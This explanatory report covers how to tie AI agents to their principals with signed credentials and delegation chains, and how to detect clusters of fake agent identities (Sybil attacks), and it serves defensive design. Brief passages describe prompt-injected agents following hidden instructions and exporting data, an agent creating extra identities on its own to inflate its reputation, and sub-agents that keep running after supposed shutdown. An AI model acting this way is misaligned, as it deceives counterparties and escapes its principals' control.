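# Linking AI Agents to Their Principals and Detecting Clusters of Fake Agent Identities

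## Agents, principals and fabricated identities

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task in steps, choosing each action based on the result of the last one. Agents answer customers, write software and make purchases, and a growing share of the parties they deal with are also agents. Someone who runs one agent can run thousands and present them as unrelated. Any reputation score, vote or market that counts participants will then count the same party many times, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. One defence is to use credentials that tie each agent to the person or organisation behind it, so that others can see when several agents have the same principal. Where such credentials are missing, statistical methods can look for groups of identities that probably have one owner.

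Agents are easy to copy because they consist entirely of software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, distinguishes the language model, which plans, from the harness, the software that turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back. A developer can run as many copies of the same model and harness as they like, and each copy has its own context and behaves as a distinct agent.

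An agent normally acts for a principal, the person or organisation responsible for it. A separate company, the operator, may run the software, often for many principals at once. Outsiders usually see neither the principal nor the operator, only an agent identity, which is the name, account or cryptographic key under which the agent appears. One running agent may hold several identities. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) explains that an identity should not be permanently tied to a network address, a device or a copy of a model, because those can change while the agent carries on.

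Four technical terms recur in this report. A key pair is two mathematically linked numbers, one secret and one public. The holder of the secret key can use it to compute a digital signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made with that secret key. A credential is an issuer's signed statement about the holder of a key, for instance that a certain company is responsible for the holder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agents carry credentials that expire, cover a stated scope and cannot be transferred to another agent. Metadata is data about an agent's activity, such as times, addresses, funding and targets, rather than what the agent writes.

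Extra identities are easy to create. On many systems, a program can register them in a loop, generating a key pair for each and submitting the public key. Keeping them active is almost as easy. In *Beyond Identity Creation*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) kept about 80,000 identities active on a single laptop core when each only had to return a signed message within two seconds. Moltbook, a social network for agents, had 1.5 million accounts belonging to some 17,000 human owners. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security firm Wiz reported finding no limit on the rate of registration. Fortune (2026) reported that one of Wiz's researchers told his own agent to register a million accounts.

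Services built for humans often ask for a phone number, and that does cost something. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, cite average prices of 26 US cents for a verification in the United States and 10 cents in Britain. But one number can verify several accounts. If a SIM card costs $K$ and supports $m$ accounts, and each account also needs something of its own that costs $c$, then $g$ accounts cost

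$$K\lceil g/m\rceil + gc.$$

At 2013 and 2014 prices, sixty accounts cost $5.38 when each 42-cent card served five accounts. Buying a separate verification code for each account would have cost $8.74. So even where there is a price per identity, an attacker may pay well under it.

### The map from identities to principals

Some notation makes the later arguments shorter. It follows Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, a mathematical study of markets in which one trader can pose as many. Let $N$ be the set of identities in a system and $P$ the set of principals. The ownership map

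$$\pi : N \to P$$

assigns to each identity the one principal who owns it. The identities that principal $p$ owns form the set

$$C_p = \{\, i \in N : \pi(i) = p \,\},$$

and $p$'s share of all identities is $s_p = |C_p|/|N|$. Suppose ten principals have one identity each and an eleventh has ninety. A vote by identity gives the eleventh 90% of the votes, while a vote by principal would give it one in eleven.

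The share of identities a principal controls matters in markets as well as in voting. Nag proved, for one market mechanism and under smoothness assumptions, that a principal's gain from coordinated false reports approaches zero as the market grows, provided every principal's share of the identities also approaches zero. A principal who keeps a fixed share can continue to profit.

The map $\pi$ exists even though outsiders usually cannot see it. Binding and detection are both attempts to learn something about $\pi$, and often much less than the whole map is enough. For example, to discount an endorsement, it is enough to know that $\pi(i) = \pi(j)$, without knowing who the common owner is.

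Having a large $C_p$ is not misconduct in itself. Nag calls an identity a Sybil whenever its owner has another one, so two customer-service agents that carry the same company's name would both be Sybils. That definition suits his theorems but is too broad for judging conduct. Here, a Sybil cluster is a set of identities under one controller *that are presented as independent*. The controller is whoever actually directs an agent, normally its principal. If an intruder hijacks the agent, the intruder becomes the controller, and $\pi$, which records who answers for an identity, no longer identifies who directs the agent.

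### Four identities and a reputation

Reid and colleagues illustrate the attack with four identities, A, B, C and D, that all belong to one party. A, B and C each report good dealings with D to a reputation system. A newcomer looks up D's record, finds three satisfied counterparties and trusts D.

Call that party $m$, so that $\pi(A)=\pi(B)=\pi(C)=\pi(D)=m$, and write $R(D)$ for the set of identities that endorsed D. The reputation system counts $|R(D)| = 3$. What the newcomer wants is the number of principals, other than D's own, who vouch for D:

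$$|\pi(R(D)) \setminus \{\pi(D)\}| = |\{m\} \setminus \{m\}| = 0.$$

The three reports in D's favour would count as one if D belonged to someone else, but they count as zero because they come from D's own principal. If an honest party that D has cheated files a warning, D has three reports in its favour and one against when counted by identity, but none in its favour and one against when counted by independent principal.

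Examining the reports one at a time would not have helped the newcomer, because the fraud lies in how the identities are related. Each signature is valid, and each identity may also hold a valid credential. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes the threat as a swarm of distinct, individually valid agent identities.

When identities are easy to create, a cheat can also use a new one to escape a record of misconduct. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, name both uses, amplifying influence and evading punishment. If complaints about D pile up, $m$ can retire D and come back as E with a clean history. A system that linked both agents to the same principal, $\pi(D)=\pi(E)$, could apply the complaints to E.

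### Douceur's argument

The term "Sybil attack" and the classic analysis of it both date from 2002. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur credited his Microsoft colleague Brian Zill with suggesting the term, which comes from the title of a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer networks, where users' computers store files for one another. Such a network keeps copies of a file on several machines in case one is hostile, but this gives no protection if a single machine is posing as all of them.

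His argument starts from what a remote party can observe. In his model, participants ("entities") interact only by exchanging messages through a shared medium. The model excludes private cables because a cable would already show the listener that something distinct is at the far end. A participant therefore knows another only through the messages that arrive under some identity. Cryptography makes an identity durable, since only the holder of the secret key can keep signing with it. Signatures can show that two messages came from the same key, but not that two keys have different holders, because one party can hold both.

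Douceur's model otherwise favors the defender, since every message arrives and nobody can jam the network. If the defender cannot establish that identities are distinct even under these conditions, it will be no easier on the real internet.

The next premise is that a participant can rely on a trusted authority, its own checks, or the word of others to tell whether two identities belong to different parties. Without an authority, its own checks can only be tests of resources, because two parties can convince a third that they are distinct only by doing something that one party could not do alone. In Douceur's example, the checker sends each identity a random number $y$ and asks for values $x$ and $z$ such that a scrambling function, applied to $x$, $y$ and $z$ joined together, gives a result ending in $n$ zeros. Solving this puzzle takes a number of attempts proportional to $2^{n-1}$, while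 checking an answer takes one application of the function.

Unequal resources spoil the test. The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, whose resources Douceur calls $r_M$, or the system will shut that participant out. An attacker with $\rho$ times as much can then pass the test about $\rho$ times over:

$$g = \lfloor \rho \rfloor \text{ identities.}$$

Making the puzzle harder excludes honest users before it troubles the attacker.

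Timing matters as well. If the checker tests identities one after another, the attacker solves the first puzzle, frees its computer and solves the second under a new name, and so on without limit. Every identity must face the test at the same moment. (Storage is a partial exception, since a checker can keep asking to see pieces of the data it told each identity to hold, but then honest participants must give up most of their disks to the test.)

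The remaining option is to rely on the word of others, which brings back the A-to-D pattern. If a participant accepts any identity that $q$ accepted identities vouch for, an attacker that gets $q$ identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. With $q=3$, one attacker with the resources of four minimal participants can do this. Even an attacker with minimal resources can obtain multiple identities if honest participants run their tests at different times. It can show one identity to the first $q$ of them and another to the next $q$, ending with $\lfloor |C|/q \rfloor$ fully vouched identities, where $|C|$ is the number of honest participants. With a thousand honest participants and $q=10$, it gets a hundred identities.

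Douceur concluded that, without an authority, a system would need nearly equal resources among all participants, simultaneous testing of every identity by everyone, and more required vouchers than there are faulty participants in the whole system. He thought these conditions unrealistic at scale, and the hardware of 2026 bears him out on the first. Maleki and colleagues calculated the share of active identities that an attacker could hold against 10,000 honest participants with one device each, depending on what every identity must do in each period:

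| Task for each identity | Attacker's hardware | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a message | 1 processor core | 89% |
| Solve a hash puzzle | 1 graphics chip | 26% |
| Solve a hash puzzle | 10 graphics chips | 78% |
| Complete a sequential computation | 1 processor core | 0.07% |
| Complete a sequential computation | 100 processor cores | 6.5% |
| Complete a sequential computation | 1,000 processor cores | 41% |

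The sequential computation is their own proposal. Its steps must run one after another, so a thousand chips finish one computation no sooner than a single chip does, and the fastest ordinary processors are only two to eight times as fast as the slowest supported device. All identities receive a fresh random value and face a common deadline, which meets Douceur's requirement of simultaneity. This lowers $\rho$ per machine from thousands to single figures, but it still does not give one identity per principal. The processor time costs less than a cent per identity per month, and a company with a data centre can outnumber a person with a laptop by passing the test for more identities.

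### What the argument leaves open

Douceur's impossibility result applies only to initially unknown parties who lack a common authority. That authority can be implicit. Douceur counted the body that assigns network addresses as an authority when a system identifies computers by address, and the manufacturer as one when a system relies on keys built into hardware. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that he offered no method for an authority to ensure one identity per entity, and that in practice somebody has to check by hand or in person.

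The argument also does not show that extra identities always give an advantage. If votes are proportional to money deposited, splitting one deposit among a hundred identities gains nothing, although the rich then have more votes. Reputation rules can have a similar property. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that agents maintain, draws on a result by Cheng and Friedman about systems in which an agent cannot raise its trust by creating more identities. If trust spreads only from a few identities that everyone accepts at the start, praise from A, B and C does nothing for D, because they have no trust to pass on. But an honest newcomer has no trust either, and somebody must choose the initial identities, which brings back a small authority.

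Douceur showed that strangers cannot prove they are distinct, but his result leaves open the possibility of detecting that one party is behind many identities. Identities that share a funding source, an address or a timetable may have a common owner. Attackers have an economic reason to share resources, since doing so makes identities cheaper, but Maleki and colleagues note that this sharing can also give a defender something to cluster on. Such traces can be good evidence of a common owner, though their absence proves nothing, because an attacker in Douceur's model need not leave any.

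### Two foundations and a means of recovery

Reid and colleagues propose three controls against Sybil attacks and label them by function. A foundational control provides infrastructure that other controls depend on. A recovery control detects a failure already under way and limits the harm.

Proof of personhood would limit each human principal to one root credential, from which the credentials of all their agents derive. The limit would not work if it applied to the agents themselves. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that proofs of personhood rely on a body or a web of social ties, whereas an agent has no body and its capabilities can be copied very easily.

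Principal binding, the other foundation, is a verifiable link from each agent identity to its principal, so that others can tell when several agents have the same one. In the notation above, binding reveals enough of $\pi$ to show this, and personhood prevents one principal from appearing in $P$ several times. Each is weak without the other. If $m$ can obtain four root credentials, A, B, C and D will appear to have four different principals even when binding works correctly. If $m$ has only one root credential but can register agents without using it, the limit on credentials does not restrict those agents.

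Behavioural detection, the recovery control, uses metadata and behaviour to infer statistically which identities probably form a Sybil cluster. It estimates $\pi$ where nobody has disclosed it, which is currently most cases. The technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted issuer, and no one can compel people who host their own agents to adopt any of the standards. Detection also starts late, because a new identity leaves no metadata until it acts, and by then it may already have dealt with D.

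## When two agents count as having the same controller

The identities A, B, C and D can "belong together" in several ways. They may act for the same principal, take directions from the same controller, run on the same operator's machines or use the same language model. They may also belong to separate parties who have agreed to act together. Designers of defences often fail to distinguish these relations. For instance, *Toward Web 4.0* describes the problem as one operator spawning many agents that look independent, and suggests that an agent's uniqueness might rest on a fingerprint of its model, a statement from its operator or a deposit of money. A model fingerprint would not distinguish two rival firms that had licensed the same model, and it would make a firm that used two models look like two firms. A statement from the operator would help only if the operator vouched for who its customers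 were.

### Five relations

The ownership map $\pi$ gives the principal of each identity, and the maps $\kappa$, $\omega$ and $\mu$ give its controller, operator and model. Two identities $i$ and $j$ have the same principal when $\pi(i)=\pi(j)$, the same controller when $\kappa(i)=\kappa(j)$, and likewise for the operator and the model.

A principal answers for an agent, and Reid and colleagues add that the agent acts on the principal's authority. Control, by contrast, is a matter of fact and can pass to someone else in the middle of a task. In practice, the controller is whoever gives the instructions the agent is following when it acts. If those instructions come from another agent, the controller is the person or organisation at the top of the chain. An operator could usually take over the agents on its machines, but as long as the operator carries out its customers' wishes, the customers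 are the controllers.

Running on the same model is weak evidence that two agents have the same owner. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, separates four things that can each have an identity: the trained model, the agent as someone has configured it, the running process, and the authority that a principal has delegated. Two deployments of one model have the same identity at the model level even when they behave differently, and one configuration may run as thousands of processes.

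Coordination is a relation between agents' actions, regardless of who owns the agents. Agents of different principals can coordinate by discussing a plan openly, observing one another or exchanging hidden signals. Unlike the other four relations, coordination is not transitive. If $i$ has the same controller as $j$, and $j$ has the same controller as $k$, then $i$ and $k$ have the same controller. But $j$ may trade favours with $i$ in one market and with $k$ in another, while $i$ and $k$ have never dealt with each other. Software that joins coordinating pairs into groups can therefore put $i$ and $k$ in the same cluster.

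### Eight hard cases

Each row of the table compares two agents. "Either" means that the case does not settle the matter.

| Two agents | Same principal | Same controller | Same operator | Same model | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of a firm's 500 openly declared agents | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| An assistant and its sub-agent | Yes | Yes, while supervised | Usually | Often | Yes |
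| Agents of two customers of one hosting company | No | No | Yes | Often | No |
| A hijacked agent and the intruder's own agent | No | Yes | Either | Either | Yes |
| Agents of two owners paid to endorse each other | No | No | Either | Either | Yes |
| A firm's agent and its shell company's agent | Not on paper | Yes | Either | Either | Usually |
| A banned identity and its replacement | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually | Not necessarily |
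| Two copies running under one identity | Yes | Usually | Either | Usually | Either |

The 500 declared agents have nearly everything in common, but they deceive nobody. Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy similarly allows an editor to run bots (programs that edit automatically) under separate accounts clearly linked to the editor's main one. The extra accounts do not give the editor a bigger say, because the rules apply "per person, not per account". By the same logic, a firm may run 500 agents, but this does not entitle it to 500 votes.

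From outside, the agents of the hosting company's thousand customers can look much like the firm's 500. They share network addresses and perhaps a model, but they have a thousand principals, which is what matters for a vote. For other purposes, the common operator matters more. Douceur mentions networks that split data into fragments and give each to a different party so that nobody can read the whole. Ten agents with ten principals would pass a check for common ownership, but if one company hosted them all, it could reassemble the data.

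A sub-agent's principal and controller are easy to identify while its supervisor is running. An assistant that books a trip may start one sub-agent to compare flights and another to read hotel reviews, and both have the assistant's principal and controller. If the assistant asks an airline's agent for a fare, that agent still acts for the airline, so handing over a task does not by itself create a common principal. Sub-agents can keep running after their supervisor stops. Reid and colleagues describe instances that continue to run after an organisation believes it has shut them down. The organisation is still responsible for them but nobody directs them, so $\pi$ has a value and $\kappa$ has none.

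A hijacking changes $\kappa$ but not $\pi$. Otsuka and colleagues describe an agent that takes in hostile text during a task and starts following the instructions in it. Its signature is still correct and its model still matches the registered one, so it passes every check. An intruder who hijacks one agent at each of twenty companies controls twenty identities, each with a different genuine principal. Reid and colleagues also count the use of compromised agents as a Sybil attack. They cite work by Cui and Du on group debates, in which a minority of agents under an attacker's control argued so confidently that the rest adopted the attacker's conclusion. The attacker was the controller of only that minority, because the other agents were still following their own instructions when they changed their answers.

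Suppose next that two shop owners each accept money to have their agents praise the other's shop. Each shop's agent D now has an endorsement from one other principal, so the count of independent endorsers, $|\pi(R(D)) \setminus \{\pi(D)\}|$, is 1, as it would be for honest praise. Knowing who owns every agent would not reveal the deal. Each owner still decides what their own agent does, and could refuse to give the praise even after being paid. If an owner instead sells the use of the account, the buyer directs the agent, as an intruder would, but with the owner's consent.

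When a firm runs agents through a shell company, the agents act on behalf of the firm, but the shell is responsible for them on paper, so each company meets only one part of the definition of a principal. American antitrust law has the same difficulty. A company cannot conspire with itself, so courts must decide when two companies count as one. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other. In 2010 it held that football teams licensing their trademarks through one joint company could still be separate decision-makers. In both cases the court considered who made the decisions rather than relying on legal form. A credential issuer that checked only the company register would count the shell and the firm behind it as two principals and miss their common controller.

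A replacement identity created after a ban has the same principal and controller as the old one, even if the two never act together. Wikipedia permits a replacement account as a "clean start" only if no sanction is in force against the old account, its owner stops using it, and the new account stays out of the old disputes. Switching accounts while a sanction is in force is evasion. All five relations can be identical in both cases, so they cannot distinguish a clean start from evasion. The distinction depends on whether others were entitled to hold the old identity's record against the new one.

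Hundreds of copies of an agent running under one identity are the reverse of a Sybil cluster, which has more identities than controllers. Otsuka and colleagues still call it a Sybil attack when the copies inflate participation counts. That would happen on a service that counts connections or submissions, but not on one that counts identities. Many organisations share identities between agents just for convenience. In a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee, which Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% ran agents on shared keys. The copies then share a single reputation, and a newcomer cannot tell which of them earned it. Wikipedia forbids most shared accounts for a similar reason, since an account is supposed to represent one person's edits.

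An intruder may also take over only one copy of an agent, so that a single identity has two controllers. So $\kappa$ is strictly defined for a running agent at a given moment, and for an identity only when the same party controls all its copies. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* classes both a swarm of identities and the impersonation of one registered agent as spoofing, but counting principals would address only the swarm.

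### Competing definitions

Douceur defined the Sybil attack as "the forging of multiple identities". In his model, an honest party presents one identity, while a dishonest one may present a legitimate identity and any number of counterfeits. A principal with $k>1$ identities therefore has $k-1$ counterfeits under Douceur's model and $k$ Sybils under Nag's broader definition, which treats none of them as legitimate. The firm with 500 declared agents would have 499 counterfeits under the first or 500 Sybils under the second, although it has hidden nothing.

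Nag has a reason to leave out intent and disclosure. His market calculates prices from identities, so splitting one identity into two can distort prices even if everyone knows who owns them. In his example, a trader owns good A and would accept either A alone or A together with B. She replaces her one identity with two, each holding a half chance of A, and has one ask for A and the other for B. The market then registers more demand for B, although the goods and the people are the same, and the new prices can favour her. His definitions also use "owned" and "controlled" interchangeably, which is harmless in this market but would misclassify a hijacked agent, since its owner no longer controls it.

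Reid and colleagues describe a single agent that "presents as many distinct counterparties to achieve a strategic goal". The word "presents" excludes a firm that declares that its agents are its own. The strategic goal is harder to apply as a test, because honest firms also have strategic goals and outsiders can rarely establish a purpose. In their example, an agent discovers extra identities as an unconventional way to raise its reputation, which its principal may not have intended. Their glossary omits the goal and refers to one party manufacturing the appearance of diversity, which is closer to the actual problem.

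Researchers who study human accounts have had a similar disagreement. In the older usage, a sockpuppet is a false online identity used to deceive. *An Army of Me* (Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) defines a sockpuppet as any account whose controller has at least one other account. Because this definition does not require deception, the researchers could investigate how often the accounts deceived people. They identified 3,656 such accounts on nine discussion sites with 2.9 million users. Some were "pretenders", which posed as separate people, and others were "non-pretenders", whose common owner was obvious to other users.

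Pretenders tended to post in the same discussions, and their posts drew more downvotes, reports and deletions. Non-pretenders tended to keep to separate discussions and wrote longer, more readable posts. In about 30% of pairs, one account supported the other, and the supporters tended to be pretenders. In about 10%, one account attacked the other, and the attackers were no more likely than usual to be pretenders. So people hid the connection mainly when they wanted to fake agreement. This is decent evidence that misuse is linked more to hiding the connection between accounts than to having several accounts, but Kumar and colleagues had to infer common control from addresses and timing because they had no independent record of who owned each account.

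Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, kept that definition but added that the accounts must at some point operate concurrently. This requirement distinguishes sockpuppetry from ban evasion, which other researchers treat as a separate detection task. As a general rule, it would miss a controller who posts fifty reviews from fifty identities, abandoning each identity before opening the next. No two identities would be active at the same time, but all fifty reviews would remain visible to readers.

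Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, which covers Facebook and Instagram, applies to networks that are controlled by "the same individual or individuals" and that aim either to deceive the company or its users or to evade enforcement. It covers evasion even if the accounts do not overlap in time. The policy also suits hijacking, because when the people behind a network have co-opted a genuine group or page, Meta may remove them and let the uninvolved members stay.

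### What makes a cluster fabricated

The definitions differ largely because they serve different jobs: proving theorems, measuring behaviour, enforcing rules. For judging conduct, a cluster is fabricated when one controller directs the identities, conceals this from those who rely on them, and uses them where others assume independence. A comparison makes the last part more exact. Let $W(S)$ be the weight that a procedure gives to a set of identities $S$ when it takes them for separate parties, and $W^{*}(S)$ the weight it would give them if it knew of the common controller. Independence matters to the procedure when

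$$W(S) > W^{*}(S).$$

When A, B and C endorse D, $W=3$ and $W^{*}=0$. When a new identity replaces a banned one, the extra weight is the clean record that a newcomer gets.

A controller may therefore have many identities if it discloses the link between them, and sometimes even if it does not. Wikipedia lets an editor who writes under their real name keep a second, unlinked account for a subject that is controversial in their family or profession. The editor must not use both accounts on the same article or in the same discussion, so nobody counts them twice.

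Nag's trader could profit with both identities fully declared, but this shows that a market can have a bad counting rule, not that the condition is wrong. The market could change the rule, for instance by adding up each principal's identities before it sets prices. If she hides the link, nobody knows which identities to add up. Disclosure also has to reach the system that counts the identities. A reputation system that reads only signed messages can't use an owner's name in a company register.

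Secrecy is common in honest business too. A developer who wants forty adjoining plots may send forty apparently unconnected agents to buy them, so that the sellers do not raise their prices. The sellers would have liked to know about the connection, but none was counting buyers, and $W$ and $W^{*}$ include only the weight that identities gain by being taken for separate parties. The agents are therefore not a fabricated cluster, though they would be if the land were sold at one plot per customer.

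Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, raises a deeper difficulty: what a decision-maker needs is independent evidence, and that can be missing when nobody has common control or bad intentions. Three analysts who all work from the same credit-rating report add little to one another, even if they have never met. Bara calls an additional report $Z$ an epistemic Sybil when

$$I(\Theta; Z \mid R) = 0,$$

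meaning that $Z$ carries no information about the unknown quantity $\Theta$ beyond what the earlier reports $R$ already contain. In an experiment with language-model agents, Bara kept the underlying evidence fixed at one source and raised the number of reports from 1 to 32. A method of combining the reports that assumed independence became so overconfident that its stated range contained the true value only 26% of the time, down from 94%. With the number of reports fixed and the number of separate sources raised to 16, the problem disappeared.

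A firm can mislead itself by sending one document to a dozen of its own agents and treating their agreement as confirmation, so ruling out fake identities does not show that reports are independent. Two agents of one principal can also report from two different instruments, in which case their reports should count as two pieces of evidence. When reports share evidence, the remedy is to record where the information in each one came from, whoever wrote it. A ban or a penalty makes sense only where somebody has misrepresented who is speaking.

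The paid shop owners also fall outside the condition, though their praise is worth no more than A's praise of D. Wikipedia deliberately blurs the distinction between colluding users and one user with several accounts. Its policy forbids recruiting friends to support one side of a dispute, and a 2005 decision of its Arbitration Committee allows the site to treat several users with similar habits as one user with sockpuppets when nobody can tell which they are. This is sensible for discounting votes, but the two threats grow at different rates. Otsuka and colleagues point out that human collusion requires willing participants, whereas an attack with copied agents requires only enough computing power. Each additional paid endorser is also another person who might refuse the offer or report it.

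Finally, agents can have the same controller even if their principal didn't plan it. If an agent registers extra identities on its own initiative while pursuing its principal's task, their endorsements are as worthless as if the principal had ordered the registrations. What the principal knew affects the penalty but not whether the identities count as having the same controller.

### What a credential shows and what metadata suggests

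Credentials are best suited to showing that two agents have the same principal. If both agents' credentials derive from one root credential, they have the same principal, provided the issuer checked properly. Different roots are much weaker evidence that the principals differ, because one root may belong to a shell company. An operator can also sign statements that both agents are running on its machines, which would show that they have the same operator. Neither credentials nor these statements establish who is directing an agent now. The issuer signed before the agent acted, and a hijacked agent keeps its credentials.

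Metadata can suggest common control, because whoever directs the agents often also pays for them and decides when they run. But a common operator leaves similar traces. Kumar and colleagues linked two accounts if, at least three times, both had posted from the same address in the same discussion within 15 minutes. They first discarded the busiest 5% of addresses on each site, since many unrelated people may share them. Many unrelated people may also share a hosting company's address, but discarding it would also discard any Sybil cluster that the company hosts.

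They then built groups in which each account had a link to at least one other. This is safe if every link reflects common control, but a single mistaken link, such as one between housemates, can join two unrelated groups. For this reason, Wikipedia advises people who share a connection to declare it. It also warns in its policy that the tool its investigators use to compare addresses can reveal a technical link between two accounts but cannot confirm that they are unconnected.

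Credentials are therefore evidence about $\pi$, while metadata is evidence about $\kappa$ or $\omega$, and a disagreement between them can be informative. If agents with twenty different principals suddenly start sending money to the same address, their credentials may all be genuine. The principals may have made a deal, or the agents may share a model that reacts to the same news in the same way. But one intruder may also have taken over all the agents, in which case the principals should be warned.

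## How a credential ties an agent to its principal

A credential can show that two agents have the same principal only if a series of signed statements leads from each agent back to that principal. Suppose a bakery wants an agent to buy flour from a mill that has never dealt with the bakery. The mill has no reason to believe the agent's claim to act for the bakery.

### Following one credential

An issuer first checks that the bakery is a real company and that the applicant may act for it, for instance by consulting the company register and asking a director for identity documents. For a private person, the check might resemble the one in *Know Your Agent*, a demonstration by Dock, which sells credential software. In it, a man shows a driving licence stored on his phone and passes a biometric match. The later signatures pass on the result of this check but cannot make it more reliable.

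The bakery generates a key pair, sends the issuer the public key and signs a random number to prove that it holds the secret key. The issuer then signs a statement, called the root credential, that the public key belongs to the bakery. The bakery should keep this secret key away from its agents, because anyone who obtains it can create agents in the bakery's name.

The agent gets its own key pair. If it used a director's password instead, the mill couldn't tell the agent's orders from the director's, and the bakery couldn't shut out the agent without shutting out the director too. Giving the agent a password would be quicker, though, and *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people commonly do this.

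Next, the bakery signs a delegation, which might look like this:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Delegator | Bakery's public key | Leads back to the root credential |
| Delegate | Agent's public key | Lets others check the agent's signatures |
| Relation | Own agent | Separates the bakery's agents from contractors |
| Scope | Order flour, up to €2,000 per order | Limits what the agent may do |
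| Audience | The mill's ordering service | Prevents use elsewhere |
| Validity | 7 to 14 December 2026 | Ends the authority automatically |
| Sub-delegation | One further level | Limits the length of the chain |
| Status | Address of a revocation list | Lets the bakery cancel early |
| Signature | Made with the bakery's secret key | Exposes any alteration |

Write $k_x$ for the public key of party $x$, and $\sigma_x(\dots)$ for a statement that $x$ has signed. If $I$ is the issuer, $p$ the bakery and $a$ its agent, the chain so far has two links:

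$$L_0=\sigma_I(k_p,\ \text{company details},\ T_0), \qquad L_1=\sigma_p(k_a,\ S_1,\ T_1).$$

Here $S_1$ is the set of actions the bakery permits, and $T_0$ and $T_1$ are the expiry times.

To place an order, the agent presents both links and signs the order together with a random number that the mill has just sent, so that an eavesdropper cannot replay an old order. The mill needs only the issuer's public key in advance. It uses that key to check $L_0$, the bakery's key inside $L_0$ to check $L_1$, and the agent's key inside $L_1$ to check the order. It also confirms that the order falls within $S_1$ and that neither link has expired or appears on a revocation list.

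*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends that the service also set its own limits, whatever the credential permits. The service might cap spending or ask the person to confirm anything irreversible. Afterwards it sends the person a receipt so they can challenge what the agent did in their name.

Revocation is not instant. Suppose a thief copies the agent's key when the delegation has $r$ hours left, the bakery notices after $d$ hours, and the mill fetches a new revocation list every $\delta$ hours. The thief can then use the key for at most

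$$\min(r,\ d+\delta) \text{ hours.}$$

If a stolen delegation has five days left, the theft takes two days to notice, and the revocation list is updated hourly, the thief can use the delegation for up to 49 hours. If the bakery issued one-hour delegations instead, the thief would have at most an hour, even if nobody noticed the theft, unless they could also get the delegation renewed.

If the agent starts a sub-agent $b$ to compare delivery dates, it signs a further link, $L_2=\sigma_a(k_b, S_2, T_2)$. The mill accepts this link only if $S_2 \subseteq S_1$ and $T_2 \le T_1$. Under this rule, which Otsuka and colleagues call scope attenuation, each delegation may narrow the permitted actions but never widen them. The mill now follows three links to the same root, concludes that $\pi(a)=\pi(b)=p$, and counts the two agents as one customer.

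The "relation" field matters when an agent delegates work to an outside agent. If the buying agent authorises a haulier's agent to collect the flour, the haulier's agent holds some of the bakery's authority, but its principal is still the haulier. Software that treated every delegation as a sign of common ownership would merge the haulier with all its customers. A cheat could exploit the distinction by labelling its own agents as contractors, so the mill should accept that label only from an agent that presents its own root credential. Otherwise, it should treat the agent as having the same principal as whoever delegated to it.

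### What existing schemes bind, and to whom

Many of these steps have a counterpart in OAuth, the protocol that lets an app read someone's calendar without learning their password. The app receives a token, usually a short signed record, and sends it with each request. If an agent simply uses its owner's token, everything it does is logged under the owner's name. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a security blog post, gives the example of an agent that follows instructions hidden in a web page and exports a customer list. In the log, this looks like a legitimate export by an employee. A 2020 OAuth extension called token exchange can identify both the person who delegated (`sub`) and the agent acting on their behalf (`act`) in the same token. According to Darinor, most agent software does not use it.

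Researchers have proposed similar agent credentials. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier that other parties could use to look up information about it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) extends OAuth with credentials for the agent and for the delegation it has received. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a later white paper by South and colleagues for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, includes use cases where an agent acts for several users. Such an agent's principal changes from one task to the next, so $\pi$ has to be defined for each task, just as $\kappa$ was defined for each running agent.

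OAuth was built to control access and is less suited to counting principals. The value in `sub` normally refers to an account at the server that issued the token, so a person with accounts at two servers will appear under two values. OAuth is also weak at tracking chains of delegation. When an agent passes work to a sub-agent, the server can nest the earlier agents' names inside the new token, but under the standard, services should treat those names as information only and base access decisions on the user and the current agent. Since the server signs the whole record, the mill has to trust the server's account of who delegated to whom. Otsuka and colleagues judged that OAuth handles a single delegation well, but found no deployed standard for verifying longer chains.

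Decentralised identifiers need no central server. An agent derives an identifier from its own public key and can prove ownership by signing with the secret key. Anyone can generate an identifier, so it reveals nothing about its owner by itself. An issuer has to add a verifiable credential, a signed claim that the holder stores and shows to whomever it chooses. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* assumes that attackers can register valid identifiers at negligible cost, so it adds a time-limited delegation from a responsible human. ERC-8004, a blockchain standard for registering agents, also lets anyone add an identity. *Agent Identity Protocol*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, combines decentralised identifiers with signed delegation chains. This comes closest to the bakery's chain, but without a central identity provider, it remains unclear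 who should vouch for the principal at the top.

Web Bot Auth, another scheme under development at the IETF, ties web requests to a domain name. The company that runs a browsing agent publishes its public keys on its domain and signs parts of each request, and the website fetches the key and checks the signature. The domain usually belongs to the operator, so the signature is evidence about $\omega$ rather than $\pi$. It doesn't distinguish between a thousand customers of one assistant company, because they all arrive under the same domain. An attacker can also look like ten operators by registering ten domains.

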